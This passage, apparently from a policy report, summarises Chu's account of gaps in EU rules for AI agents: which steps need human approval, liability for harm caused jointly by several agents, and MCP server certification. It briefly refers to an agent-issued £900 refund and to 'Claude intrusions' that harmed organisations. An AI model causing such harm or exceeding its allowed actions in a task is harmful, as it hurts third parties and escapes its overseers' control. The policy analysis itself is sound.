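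- **Human approval.** Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It does not say which of an agent's 30 steps a person must approve, or whether a payment needs more scrutiny than a search.
- **Liability.** Chu finds no liability framework for harm that several agents cause together when each one's action was harmless by itself. Neither Article 15 nor Article 55 supplies one.
- **Certification.** No rule requires a security certificate specifically for MCP servers. The Cyber Resilience Act's wider requirements may reach some commercial ones from December 2027.

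Chu argues that companies won't close these gaps voluntarily, because they would pay for the controls while other people suffer most of the harm. This doesn't apply to the refund, where the shop loses its own £900 and so has good reason to install a cap. The argument fits the Claude intrusions better, because the organisations that were harmed had no say in how the tests were configured.
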